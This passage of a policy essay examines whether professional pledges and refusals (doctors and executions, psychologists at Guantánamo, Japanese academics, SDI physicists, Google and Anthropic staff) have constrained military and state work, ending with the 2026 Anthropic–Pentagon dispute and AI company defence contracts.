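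The pledge is then useful as information to the extent that it separates committed people from the rest, so its organisers have a reason not to make signing too easy. If anyone can sign in a few seconds without expecting to have to keep the promise, the list will include many people who would accept a good offer, and a colleague who relies on them may end up refusing alone.

### From small lies to weapons work

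Most people who evade tax in a game probably know that they are being dishonest, and an honesty oath reminds them of a rule they accept. But many engineers who work on weapons think they are doing the right thing, and a patriotic engineer who reflects on her values may become more eager to join a defence project. A code could stop her only by changing her mind or persuading her to go along with colleagues she disagrees with, which honesty oaths don't do.

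The experiments also involved much less money. An engineer who turns down a military project may lose a promotion or a job, whereas each grid a student reported in the Ten Commandments experiment was worth about nine cents. People might keep a promise more carefully when the decision is important enough to think about, or they might find better excuses for breaking it when their salary depends on it. The matrix experiments can't show which, because the temptation was always tiny.

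Oaths probably weaken over time. Zickfeld and colleagues tested commitments that people made before playing a short game. Someone who signed the 2018 pledge could be offered military work eight years later, when they have a mortgage and a different employer and there is a war in the news. An employer could ask staff to repeat the promise at the start of each project, as hospitals repeat safety checks before each operation, but a campaign group can't do this with its signatories.

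However, a pledge may work better if it is public. The students could cheat on the grids in private without being caught, but when the list of signers is public, journalists and colleagues can notice if one of them takes a job at a weapons company. How much this deters signers depends on whether people they respect would disapprove, and few of the American AI professionals surveyed in 2020 seemed worried about that.

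Research on small lies may be most relevant to researchers who drift into military work. A researcher who improves a language model's ability to extract facts from documents might first fix a bug that an army customer has reported, then adapt the model to intelligence reports, then help make it faster for a targeting team. Each step is small enough that she can still think of herself as someone who doesn't build weapons. Mazar, Amir and Ariely thought people cheat in a similar way, a little at a time. An oath at each new assignment might make her notice the change if the oath covered software that only proposes targets, which the 2018 pledge did not.

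Even a modest effect could matter when a few refusals are enough to stop a project. Suppose that each of the ten specialists has an independent 20% chance of refusing, and that an oath raises this by 8.5 percentage points. The best oath improved tax compliance by that much, but it is a generous estimate for a decision about weapons. The chance that at least three refuse would rise from 32% to 58%. But if five outsiders are willing to replace those who refuse, eight of the ten have to refuse to stop the project, and the oath would raise the chance of that from less than 0.01% to about 0.1%.

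## When other professions refused

Several professions have tried to withhold their skills from a government: American doctors over executions, American psychologists over interrogations, Japanese academics over military research, and American physicists over missile defence. In most of these cases the government got the work done anyway, though sometimes late and sometimes badly.

### Doctors and executions

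American states carry out most executions by lethal injection, which requires someone to find a vein and may require someone to judge whether the prisoner is unconscious. Doctors are trained to do both, but the American Medical Association has told them since 1980 not to take part. Under its current rule, set out in *Capital Punishment* (2022), doctors may hold any opinion of the death penalty but "must not participate in a legally authorized execution". They may not choose injection sites, start intravenous lines, monitor vital signs, maintain the equipment or give technical advice. They may certify death once someone else has declared it, and may give a prisoner a tranquilliser before the execution if he asks for one to relieve anxiety.

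This list bars doctors from watching the heart monitor during an execution, but few doctors seem to have read it. *Physicians' willingness to participate in the process of lethal injection* (2001) reports a survey in which only 3% of practising physicians knew of any guidelines on the subject. In the survey, 41% were willing to perform at least one forbidden act, and 25% were willing to perform five or more.

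Farber, Davis and colleagues (2000), in *Physicians' attitudes about involvement in lethal injection for capital punishment*, asked 482 doctors which of eight forbidden acts they would accept from other doctors, and 80% accepted at least one. The most widely accepted act was determining when death had occurred, so that figure makes the profession look more permissive than it was. Still, 43% accepted injecting the lethal drugs. Farber and colleagues suggest that doctors may feel free to take part because other doctors do not stigmatise it.

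The American Medical Association can do little to a doctor who breaks its rule against taking part in executions. Its heaviest penalty is expulsion, and *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions* (Alper, 2009) reported that only about 20% of American doctors were members. *Lethal Injection and Physicians*, a 2007 commentary by Black and Sade, reported that the association had expelled one member for taking part in an execution. State medical boards can take away a doctor's licence, but Alper found that none had ever disciplined a doctor over a lethal injection.

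North Carolina's medical board tried to use this power in 2007, when it warned that doctors who helped with executions could face discipline. The state's prison department sued. The legislature had required a doctor to be present at executions, and the state's supreme court ruled that punishing doctors for participating would "elevate the created Medical Board over the creator General Assembly". Courts in Georgia and California also rejected attempts to have participating doctors disciplined. Several states have passed laws that stop boards from punishing these doctors, and at least eight have declared that lethal injection is not the practice of medicine.

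Nobody knows how many doctors have refused to take part in executions, because many states keep the names of participants secret. The number may not matter much, since an execution needs only one or two doctors and the United States has about a million. If 99.9% of them refused, about 1,000 would remain. States have executed 170 people since the beginning of 2020, according to NPR's *After failed execution, health workers say Tennessee's method flouts medical ethics* (2026).

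Refusals had more effect when a state needed a specific kind of doctor. In February 2006 a federal judge let California go ahead with an execution on certain conditions, and one option was to have an anaesthesiologist present. Two anaesthesiologists agreed to help but then withdrew, and California has not executed anyone since. Their withdrawal is only part of the reason, because lawsuits over the state's methods continued for years and the governor halted all executions in 2019. Missouri also sought doctors without success, but Alper reports that it had found a new one by 2008.

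If most doctors refuse to help with executions, a state may have to rely on a bad doctor. The doctor who had been assisting Missouri admitted that he was dyslexic and sometimes confused the names of drugs, as Black and Sade recount. In Tennessee, workers spent more than an hour on 21 May 2026 trying to insert intravenous lines to execute Tony Carruthers. The doctor, Mark Fowler, then failed to insert a line into a deeper vein. He had last done this procedure in about 2013 and had no hospital privileges, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2026), a non-profit that collects data on executions. The governor granted Carruthers a one-year reprieve but said that the failure should not affect future executions.

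More than 40 Tennessee doctors and nurses wrote to the governor that such problems were predictable, because only people willing to set aside their professional ethics would do the work. They wanted the state to remove health workers from executions. Other doctors think health workers should be allowed to take part. David Waisel, an anaesthesiologist whom Alper cites, thinks it is cruel to permit executions but bar the people who could carry them out humanely. Carlo Musso, who has assisted with executions in Georgia, compares a condemned prisoner to a patient dying of cancer, "except his cancer is a court order".

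Their argument assumes that the execution will happen anyway. In that case, a doctor who refuses keeps her conscience clean, but the prisoner dies more painfully. But if enough refusals can stop the execution, as they did for a time in California, they may save the prisoner's life. A doctor who is asked to help usually can't tell whether refusals will stop the execution.

Doctors who take part can also end up doing more than they intended. One doctor whom the surgeon Atul Gawande interviewed had agreed only to monitor the prisoner's heart. Because he was in the room when things went wrong, he was soon inserting intravenous lines as well.

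The American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body that certifies specialists, can impose a stronger penalty than the medical association. Since February 2010 it has been able to revoke the certificate of any anaesthesiologist who takes part in a lethal injection, according to the board's *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014). Most hospitals require this certificate, the Death Penalty Information Center notes, so losing it could end a career. Two ethicists quoted in The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011) think the threat goes too far, although they accept that private medical groups may expel members.

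The board is not publicly known to have revoked a certificate for this reason. The threat may have deterred anaesthesiologists, but states can recruit other doctors, and somebody like Fowler, who has no hospital privileges to lose, has much less reason to worry about a certificate.

Drug companies may have obstructed executions more than doctors have. NPR reports that some governors have halted executions partly because manufacturers refuse to sell them the drugs. A state needs only one willing doctor out of a million, but it can buy a given drug from only a few companies. Even so, some states have turned to other methods, including nitrogen gas and firing squads.

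### Psychologists and interrogation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, psychologists helped design and supervise harsh interrogations at secret CIA prisons and at Guantánamo Bay, the American military prison in Cuba. Government lawyers declared the CIA's methods lawful partly because health professionals were monitoring the interrogations, according to the Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy*.

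A 2002 revision of the American Psychological Association's ethics code allowed psychologists whose ethical duties conflicted with the law or an order to follow the law or order, after first trying to resolve the conflict. Critics called this a "Nuremberg defense", after the Nazi defendants who argued that they had only obeyed orders. The association later hired a former prosecutor, David Hoffman, to investigate its dealings with the government. Hoffman, Carter and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture*, concluded that the important changes predated the September 11 attacks and were not meant to help interrogators.

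They reached a much harsher verdict on the guidelines that an association task force wrote in 2005. They found that association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to produce rules that placed no significant new limits on the department's interrogations. The association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, deliberately kept the text general. The guidelines forbade psychologists from taking part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, but the association knew that the Bush administration was defining torture very narrowly. An earlier draft would have barred psychologists from techniques that intentionally caused psychological distress, though with a large loophole. A military psychologist on the task force wrote a replacement by hand that left out this ban.

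Hoffman and colleagues think the association's main motive was to please the Defense Department, which employed many psychologists and paid for their research. The department was also deciding how large a role psychologists would have in interrogations, and the association did not want psychiatrists to take the lead. One of the association's most powerful executives was married to a psychologist who supported interrogations at Guantánamo, and nobody disclosed the conflict of interest. The American Chemical Society had similar ties to the army when it opposed the Geneva Protocol. Behnke and four other psychologists named in the report deny wrongdoing and sued Hoffman and the association for defamation, according to The Intercept's *Psychologists Vote Not to Return to Guantánamo Amid Heated Debate* (2018).

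In 2006 the American Medical Association and the American Psychiatric Association both barred their members from military interrogations, according to Common Dreams' *Torture, Impunity and the American Psychological Association* (2015). Officials relied more on psychologists, partly because they believed the psychologists' association was more supportive. With psychologists willing to help, the government had no reason to stop harsh interrogations because of the bans. The bans can't explain why it first turned to psychologists, since those interrogations had started years earlier.

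Psychologists who objected forced a referendum in 2008, and about 59% of voters chose to keep members out of unlawful detention sites unless they worked for the detainees or for human rights groups. Physicians for Human Rights (2008), which had campaigned for the change, praised it as a "dramatic policy reversal". But the association did not make the new policy an enforceable part of its ethics code, and military psychologists were still working at Guantánamo seven years later.

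The Hoffman report finally led to a ban, which the American Psychological Association's council approved in August 2015 by 157 votes to 1, with six abstentions and one recusal (American Psychological Association, 2015). Under the association's *Resolution to Amend the 2006 and 2013 Council Resolutions* (2015), psychologists may not "conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" any national security interrogation. They may work at Guantánamo only if they treat American troops or work for the detainees or an independent human rights group. The ban does not cover ordinary police interrogations, where suspects have constitutional rights.

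This time the military reacted within months. In December 2015 General John Kelly, who oversaw Guantánamo, ordered psychologists to stop working with detainees. About six had served there at a time. Many states use the association's code in licensing psychologists, and a navy spokeswoman told reporters that Kelly would "not jeopardize them losing their credentials". This is unusually direct evidence that a professional code changed what a government did, because officials gave the code as their reason.

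But the military gave up little by obeying the code. According to the spokeswoman, Guantánamo no longer held interrogations, only interviews that detainees had asked for. Psychiatrists, nurses and navy medical staff took over the detainees' mental health care. The CIA's interrogation programme had ended in 2009, and James Mitchell, one of the two psychologists who helped run it, had left the association in 2006. If the association had passed the same ban in 2002, when the government badly wanted psychologists at interrogations, officials might have looked for a way around it.

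The ban also had a drawback for detainees, who could no longer see a military psychologist. A senior Pentagon official made an "urgent request" to discuss this, and the association told him it would not change the policy. In 2018, members of the association's military division proposed letting psychologists return in a health care role. Opponents replied that detainees who had survived torture did not trust military psychologists, and some feared the change would put the profession back under military command. The council rejected the proposal by about two to one.

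### Japan's universities and the defence ministry

The Science Council of Japan, a body of 210 scholars that represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that those scientists would never do research for war. It repeated this in 1967, after people learned that the US Army had helped pay for a physics conference in Japan. Neither statement carried a penalty. Japan still developed weapons, because its defence ministry had its own research institute and worked with companies such as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries.

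The council faced a harder test in 2015, when the defence ministry opened a research fund to universities. Many of the grants were for basic science with possible military applications. The council's members disagreed about the fund. Takashi Onishi, then the council's president, thought research for self-defence could be acceptable. He also headed Toyohashi University of Technology, which had won one of the first grants.

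In March 2017 the council reaffirmed its two earlier statements. It criticised the fund because the ministry could intervene too much in the research. It asked universities to set up their own reviews of research that might have military uses, but did not tell them outright to stay away from the fund. Some universities then barred their staff from applying. In 2018 Hokkaido University gave up a grant it already had for research on reducing drag on ships.

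The ministry's figures show how applications changed:

| Year | All applications | From universities | Universities' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 109 | 58 | 53% |
| 2016 | 44 | 23 | 52% |
| 2017 | 104 | 22 | 21% |
| 2020 | 120 | 9 | 8% |
| 2024 | 203 | 44 | 22% |
| 2025 | 340 | 123 | 36% |

The largest early fall in university applications, from 58 to 23, came in 2016, before the 2017 statement. Companies and public institutes also applied much less that year, so the fall may have had little to do with ethics. University applications hardly changed in 2017, going from 23 to 22, even though the fund had grown from 600 million yen to about 11 billion. Applications from everyone else rose from 21 to 82. If university applications had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 90.

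That probably overstates the statement's effect, because the ministry had added very large grants that suited companies better. But the later fall to nine suggests that many universities did hold back. The ministry gave the money to other applicants. In 2017 it awarded 14 grants, none to a project led by a university.

By 2025 universities were applying to the fund more than twice as often as in its first year, although the council had not withdrawn its statement. In the meantime, Russia had invaded Ukraine and universities had endured years of tight budgets. In 2022 the council's president, Takaaki Kajita, had also told the government that research was difficult to divide simply into military and civilian kinds, which a university that wanted to apply could take as permission.

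The government had also put pressure on the council. In 2020 the prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six scholars it had nominated, without giving a specific reason. Some politicians in the governing party had long resented the council's position on military research. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the council from a state body into a separate corporation in October 2026, with auditors appointed by the prime minister. Supporters say the law makes the council more independent, while many of its members think it does the opposite. The law does not repeal the council's 2017 statement, but by 2025 universities were applying in record numbers despite it.

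### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles. The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, funded research on lasers, sensors and computing. In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois started a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They thought the shield could not work as promised and that trying to build it would speed up the arms race. They also feared the government would use the names of famous universities to win over Congress.

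By May 1986 about 6,500 people had signed the pledge, including about 3,700 professors and senior researchers. In the country's 20 leading physics departments, 57% of the faculty had signed. There was no penalty for breaking the pledge, and nobody seems to have checked how many signers kept it. Many had probably never intended to apply for the funding, so the signatures can't show how much research the pledge prevented.

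Officials could ignore it, at least in recruitment. They had received thousands of proposals from university researchers, far more than they could fund. The office that supported most of the academic work had roughly $100 million in 1986, out of about $2.75 billion for the whole programme. If every university in the country had refused, more than 96% of the money would still have gone to weapons laboratories, defence companies and others.

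The pledge may have had more influence on Congress. Legislators who doubted the programme could point out that most leading physicists would not work on it, and Congress repeatedly approved less money than Reagan wanted. But the Soviet Union was also collapsing by the end of the decade, budgets were tight, and the technology was difficult. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need at least ten more years of research just to judge whether laser and particle-beam weapons would work. The government spent about $30 billion over ten years and never built the shield.

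In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised SDI on computing and paid $1,000 a day. He explained publicly that nobody could trust the software, because nobody could test it under the conditions of a nuclear war. Officials could not easily dismiss him, because he was not a pacifist and had worked on military software for years. His resignation may have damaged the programme as much as several hundred signatures did. SDI soon found other advisers, but its officials still had to answer his argument.

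### What made refusal effective

The four cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature, but they show which combinations of features governments easily got around.

| | Control of a licence | Ease of replacement | Clarity of the forbidden act | Agreement in the profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and executions | Yes, but courts and legislatures protected participants | Easy, except where a state needed a specialist | Very clear | Weak in surveys, and few knew the rule |
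| Psychologists at Guantánamo | Yes, through state licences | Easy for health care | Vague in 2005, clear in 2015 | Strong in the 2015 vote, though military psychologists objected |
| Japanese universities | No | Fairly easy, with companies and public institutes | Unclear | Divided, and weaker over time |
| SDI researchers | No | Easy for most of the programme | Very clear | Strong in leading physics departments |

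Licensing helped a profession refuse work only when the government that wanted the work could not protect the people who did it from their licensing boards. State legislatures authorise executions and also create medical boards, so they could take away the boards' power to punish doctors who took part. At Guantánamo, the federal military wanted psychologists who were licensed by the states. Congress might have been able to pass a law to protect them, but it was easier to replace a few psychologists. AI researchers need no licence, so their position is closer to that of the physicists and the Japanese academics.

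In every case the government found other people for most of the work, but the search was harder when it could not lower its standards. California needed an anaesthesiologist partly because a court was watching. No court requires a machine learning expert to approve the software in a drone, so an army that can't hire the best engineers may use worse ones. If their work makes the drone less able to tell a soldier from a farmer, the farmer will suffer for the refusal much as Carruthers did. AI researchers who can train the most capable models are much scarcer than doctors, but many military systems don't need those models.

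The SDI pledge shows one way to draw a clear line around research with many uses. Its organisers asked physicists to refuse money from one programme, so physicists only had to know who was paying for a grant, which any of them could tell, and didn't have to decide which work on lasers was military. The Japanese council had a harder task, because it wanted universities to judge the possible uses of the research as well as the source of the money.

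An AI professor could easily follow a similar rule, since she knows whether a defence agency funds her laboratory. The rule would do little about a company researcher whose employer's language model ends up being used by a targeting team, because her salary comes from the company's general income and she may never handle a military grant.

AI researchers agree about autonomous weapons much as the physicists agreed about SDI, but they are divided over military work in general, as the Japanese academics were. In the 2019 survey, the share of AI researchers who strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons was almost the same as the share of leading physics faculty who signed the SDI pledge, though signing a pledge is a bigger step than answering a survey question. Very few strongly opposed work on military logistics. A professional body that tried to ban both kinds of work would probably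 split its members, as the defence fund split the Science Council.

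## AI company staff and the Pentagon, 2018 to 2026

AI company staff have no licensing board to support them, so those who object to military work have relied on petitions, public letters and resignations. These methods worked at Google within three months in 2018 but failed there in 2026, even though DeepMind, its founders and Google's chief scientist had all promised not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

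### Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied software that detected vehicles and other objects in the footage. Most Google employees first heard of the contract in March 2018, when the news site Gizmodo reported it. The company answered that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses". That did little to reassure objectors, since helping analysts find vehicles more quickly can also speed up airstrikes on them.

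About 4,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019.

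The signers made up nearly 5% of the workforce. Google could meet their main demand at little immediate cost, since the contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million in a year when its parent company took in about $137 billion. But executives had hoped for more later, and leaked emails mentioned a budget that might grow to $250 million a year.

The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google. Palantir, a data analysis company with many military customers, had reportedly taken over Google's work by 2019, and Amazon and Microsoft also won Maven contracts. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the maximum value of Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, to almost $1.3 billion. The protest therefore changed who did the work, but it is unclear how much time the Pentagon lost.

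### Google's principles and their revision

Within a week of the decision on Maven, Pichai published a set of AI principles. He said Google would not build weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Like the NeurIPS clause on a paper's "primary goal", this wording left it unclear whether general-purpose tools were allowed. Google could have argued that the principles permitted Maven's software because its purpose was to recognise objects.

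In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. By December 2022 it had won a share of a successor contract worth up to $9 billion.

Protest inside Google also became riskier. In April 2024 the company dismissed dozens of employees over sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The following month nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, but it did not end them.

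On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and another Google executive announced new principles that dropped the exclusions for weapons and surveillance. Google would judge whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks, maintain human oversight and respect international law. The two executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security.

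The best-known critic of this change is Alex Turner, whose *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes his campaign as a DeepMind research scientist. He quotes Hassabis as saying in an interview after the revision that "nothing's changed about our principles", which he considers plainly false. The old text ruled out certain weapons whatever their benefits, and the new text doesn't, though Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighs benefits against harms, as it always had.

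Turner quotes Hassabis as saying that DeepMind's founders also sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that none of its technology would be used for military or intelligence purposes. DeepMind staff had therefore seen their company make three commitments on the subject by 2018.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic was already working closely with the US military when the dispute began. It had a top secret clearance and, from July 2025, an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed military customers to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance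 of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets a government customer use a model for anything the law allows. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered similar language into every AI contract on 9 January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance laws had not anticipated what AI could do, so a promise to obey them would not protect Americans.

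Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make it supply Claude without limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

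Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. No US company had publicly received such a designation before, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

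This meant that refusing could cost a company far more than the value of the contract. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, but in court the company presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Executives at other AI companies could see that they risked similar losses if they refused too.

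### The Pentagon's case and the courts

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected leaders decide how the country fights, within the law, and that a supplier that forbids certain uses puts its own judgement above theirs. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that control over military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also had practical worries. He said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had also asked a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei later told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael warned that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during a war, and he accused the company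 of exploiting the negotiations for publicity.

It is reasonable to worry that an officer under missile attack would have to telephone a company for permission, but that worry only justifies buying from another supplier, which both Lin and Anthropic accept that the Pentagon may do. At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The lawsuits are about how far the government can go beyond choosing another supplier.

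On 27 August 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the company could not change or switch off a model after delivering it, and could not see what the military asked the model. The department also tested each new model before using it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft contract and written "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment.

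The federal appeals court in Washington considered a second designation, made under a different law, and sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from performing tasks the department thought necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

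The two courts disagree less about the technology than they seem to. Anthropic can't change a model after delivering it, but it trains every replacement, and no customer can fully check what a model has learned in training. This is true of every AI company, which is a problem for the Pentagon. In Lin's court the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic.

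On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

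### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The military was still using Claude because of the phase-out period, and the press reported that it was running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but many teams would have been working at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each decision.

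One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials quoted in press reports blamed old intelligence, too much reliance on AI, and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

Claude's role in the attack is unknown. It may have summarised reports, ranked targets or done nothing that affected the school. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such attacks and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. That is plausible, because Lin found that Anthropic has no direct view of how the military uses its models. Anthropic's staff therefore can't find out whether their work contributed to the deaths.

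Neither of Anthropic's red lines would have prevented this use. Claude was not waging autonomous war if an officer approved each attack, and the people under surveillance were not Americans. The 2018 pledge also allows it. The employees who protested in 2018 wanted Google to stay out of warfare altogether, a standard Anthropic had violated long before it refused Hegseth.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

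OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within a day of Hegseth's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI claims that its contract protects them better than Anthropic's original contract did. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

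The contract allows "all lawful purposes". Its weapons clause is much narrower than OpenAI's red line, because it forbids the department to let the model independently direct autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials can authorise weapons that select their own targets, and the clause would not forbid such weapons.

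OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes can't loosen it. In the published extract, only the directive on weapons carries a date, in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to department policy in general, which Hegseth can rewrite. Other parts of the contract may settle whether later changes apply.

On 2 March, after widespread criticism, OpenAI added a ban on surveillance of Americans (The Intercept, 2026). The ban covers personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers, which had been one of the main gaps. But it forbids only intentional surveillance. American agencies that spy on foreigners also collect many messages from Americans who talk to those foreigners, and they call this collection incidental.

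OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model than on these words. The model runs in the cloud, where OpenAI can apply its own filters, and some of the company's engineers have security clearances. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. A drone whose radio link is jammed would, but one with a working link could send pictures to a data centre and act on the reply. OpenAI would then depend on its filters and staff to notice such use.

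| | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | How the supplier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon rejected | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | It can't |
| OpenAI's contract | Not where law or policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance | Its own filters and cleared staff |
| Google's contract, as described by critics | Limits that are not binding | Limits that are not binding | Apparently very little |

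Anthropic therefore had stricter wording but no way to check compliance, while OpenAI has looser wording but, if it describes the system accurately, can see more of what happens. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports speculation that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker, because Hegseth was unlikely to grant OpenAI terms he had refused Anthropic. That is a reasonable guess, but he may have disliked Anthropic enough to refuse terms he would accept from another company.

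The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it does not supply models with the "guardrails off". Both can be true, since a model can refuse very rarely and still have some safeguards.

Google has not published its contract, which the press reported on 27 April. Turner says it reportedly has even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's, and that its ethical limits only state what the Pentagon "should not" do. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

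### Google's staff in 2026

After Department of Homeland Security officers killed two people in Minneapolis in January, Turner at first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon began pressuring Anthropic, he turned to trying to stop a military deal.

Turner thought Google would not care if 100 research engineers resigned, but would care a great deal about losing Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. He also worried that Pichai could break up a group of senior objectors by offering some of them large bonuses to stay. The ten specialists have the same problem, because they won't refuse unless they can count on each other. Turner therefore looked for one person so hard to replace that no agreement among objectors was needed.

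About 250 employees of DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition asking Dean for help. In March, Dean joined other Google and OpenAI employees in signing a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner counted 18 DeepMind employees among the signers, who acted in a personal capacity and told the court that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians also filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

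Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and has kept most of the conversation private. He also drafted contract terms and sent them to Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. The staff never gave Turner a verdict on the terms. In late April, about 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified AI work, but Google signed an agreement for such work within days.

| Date | Action at Google | Signers | What happened next |
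|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Letter against Project Maven | About 4,000 | Google let the contract end |
| May 2024 | DeepMind letter against military contracts | Nearly 200 | Google kept the contracts |
| Early 2026 | Petition to Jeff Dean | About 250 | Dean signed the court brief |
| April 2026 | Letter against classified AI work | About 600 | Google signed the Pentagon deal |

The 2018 letter had far more support. Nearly 5% of the workforce signed it, while the 600 signers in 2026 were roughly 0.3% of the about 190,000 employees at Google's parent company. Some sympathisers probably kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs. The 2026 request was also much riskier to grant. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract and the government did not retaliate, but in 2026 Pichai had just watched Hegseth try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor.

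A few people resigned. Turner left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android phone security, said that "Google management has lost its moral compass" (Collins, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, 2026). The researcher Andreas Kirsch left in October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them (Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026).

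Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned the same month. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. The day after the Pentagon deal became public, she stopped working by taking sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter she urged her colleagues to "stay human". She told the BBC that her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life.

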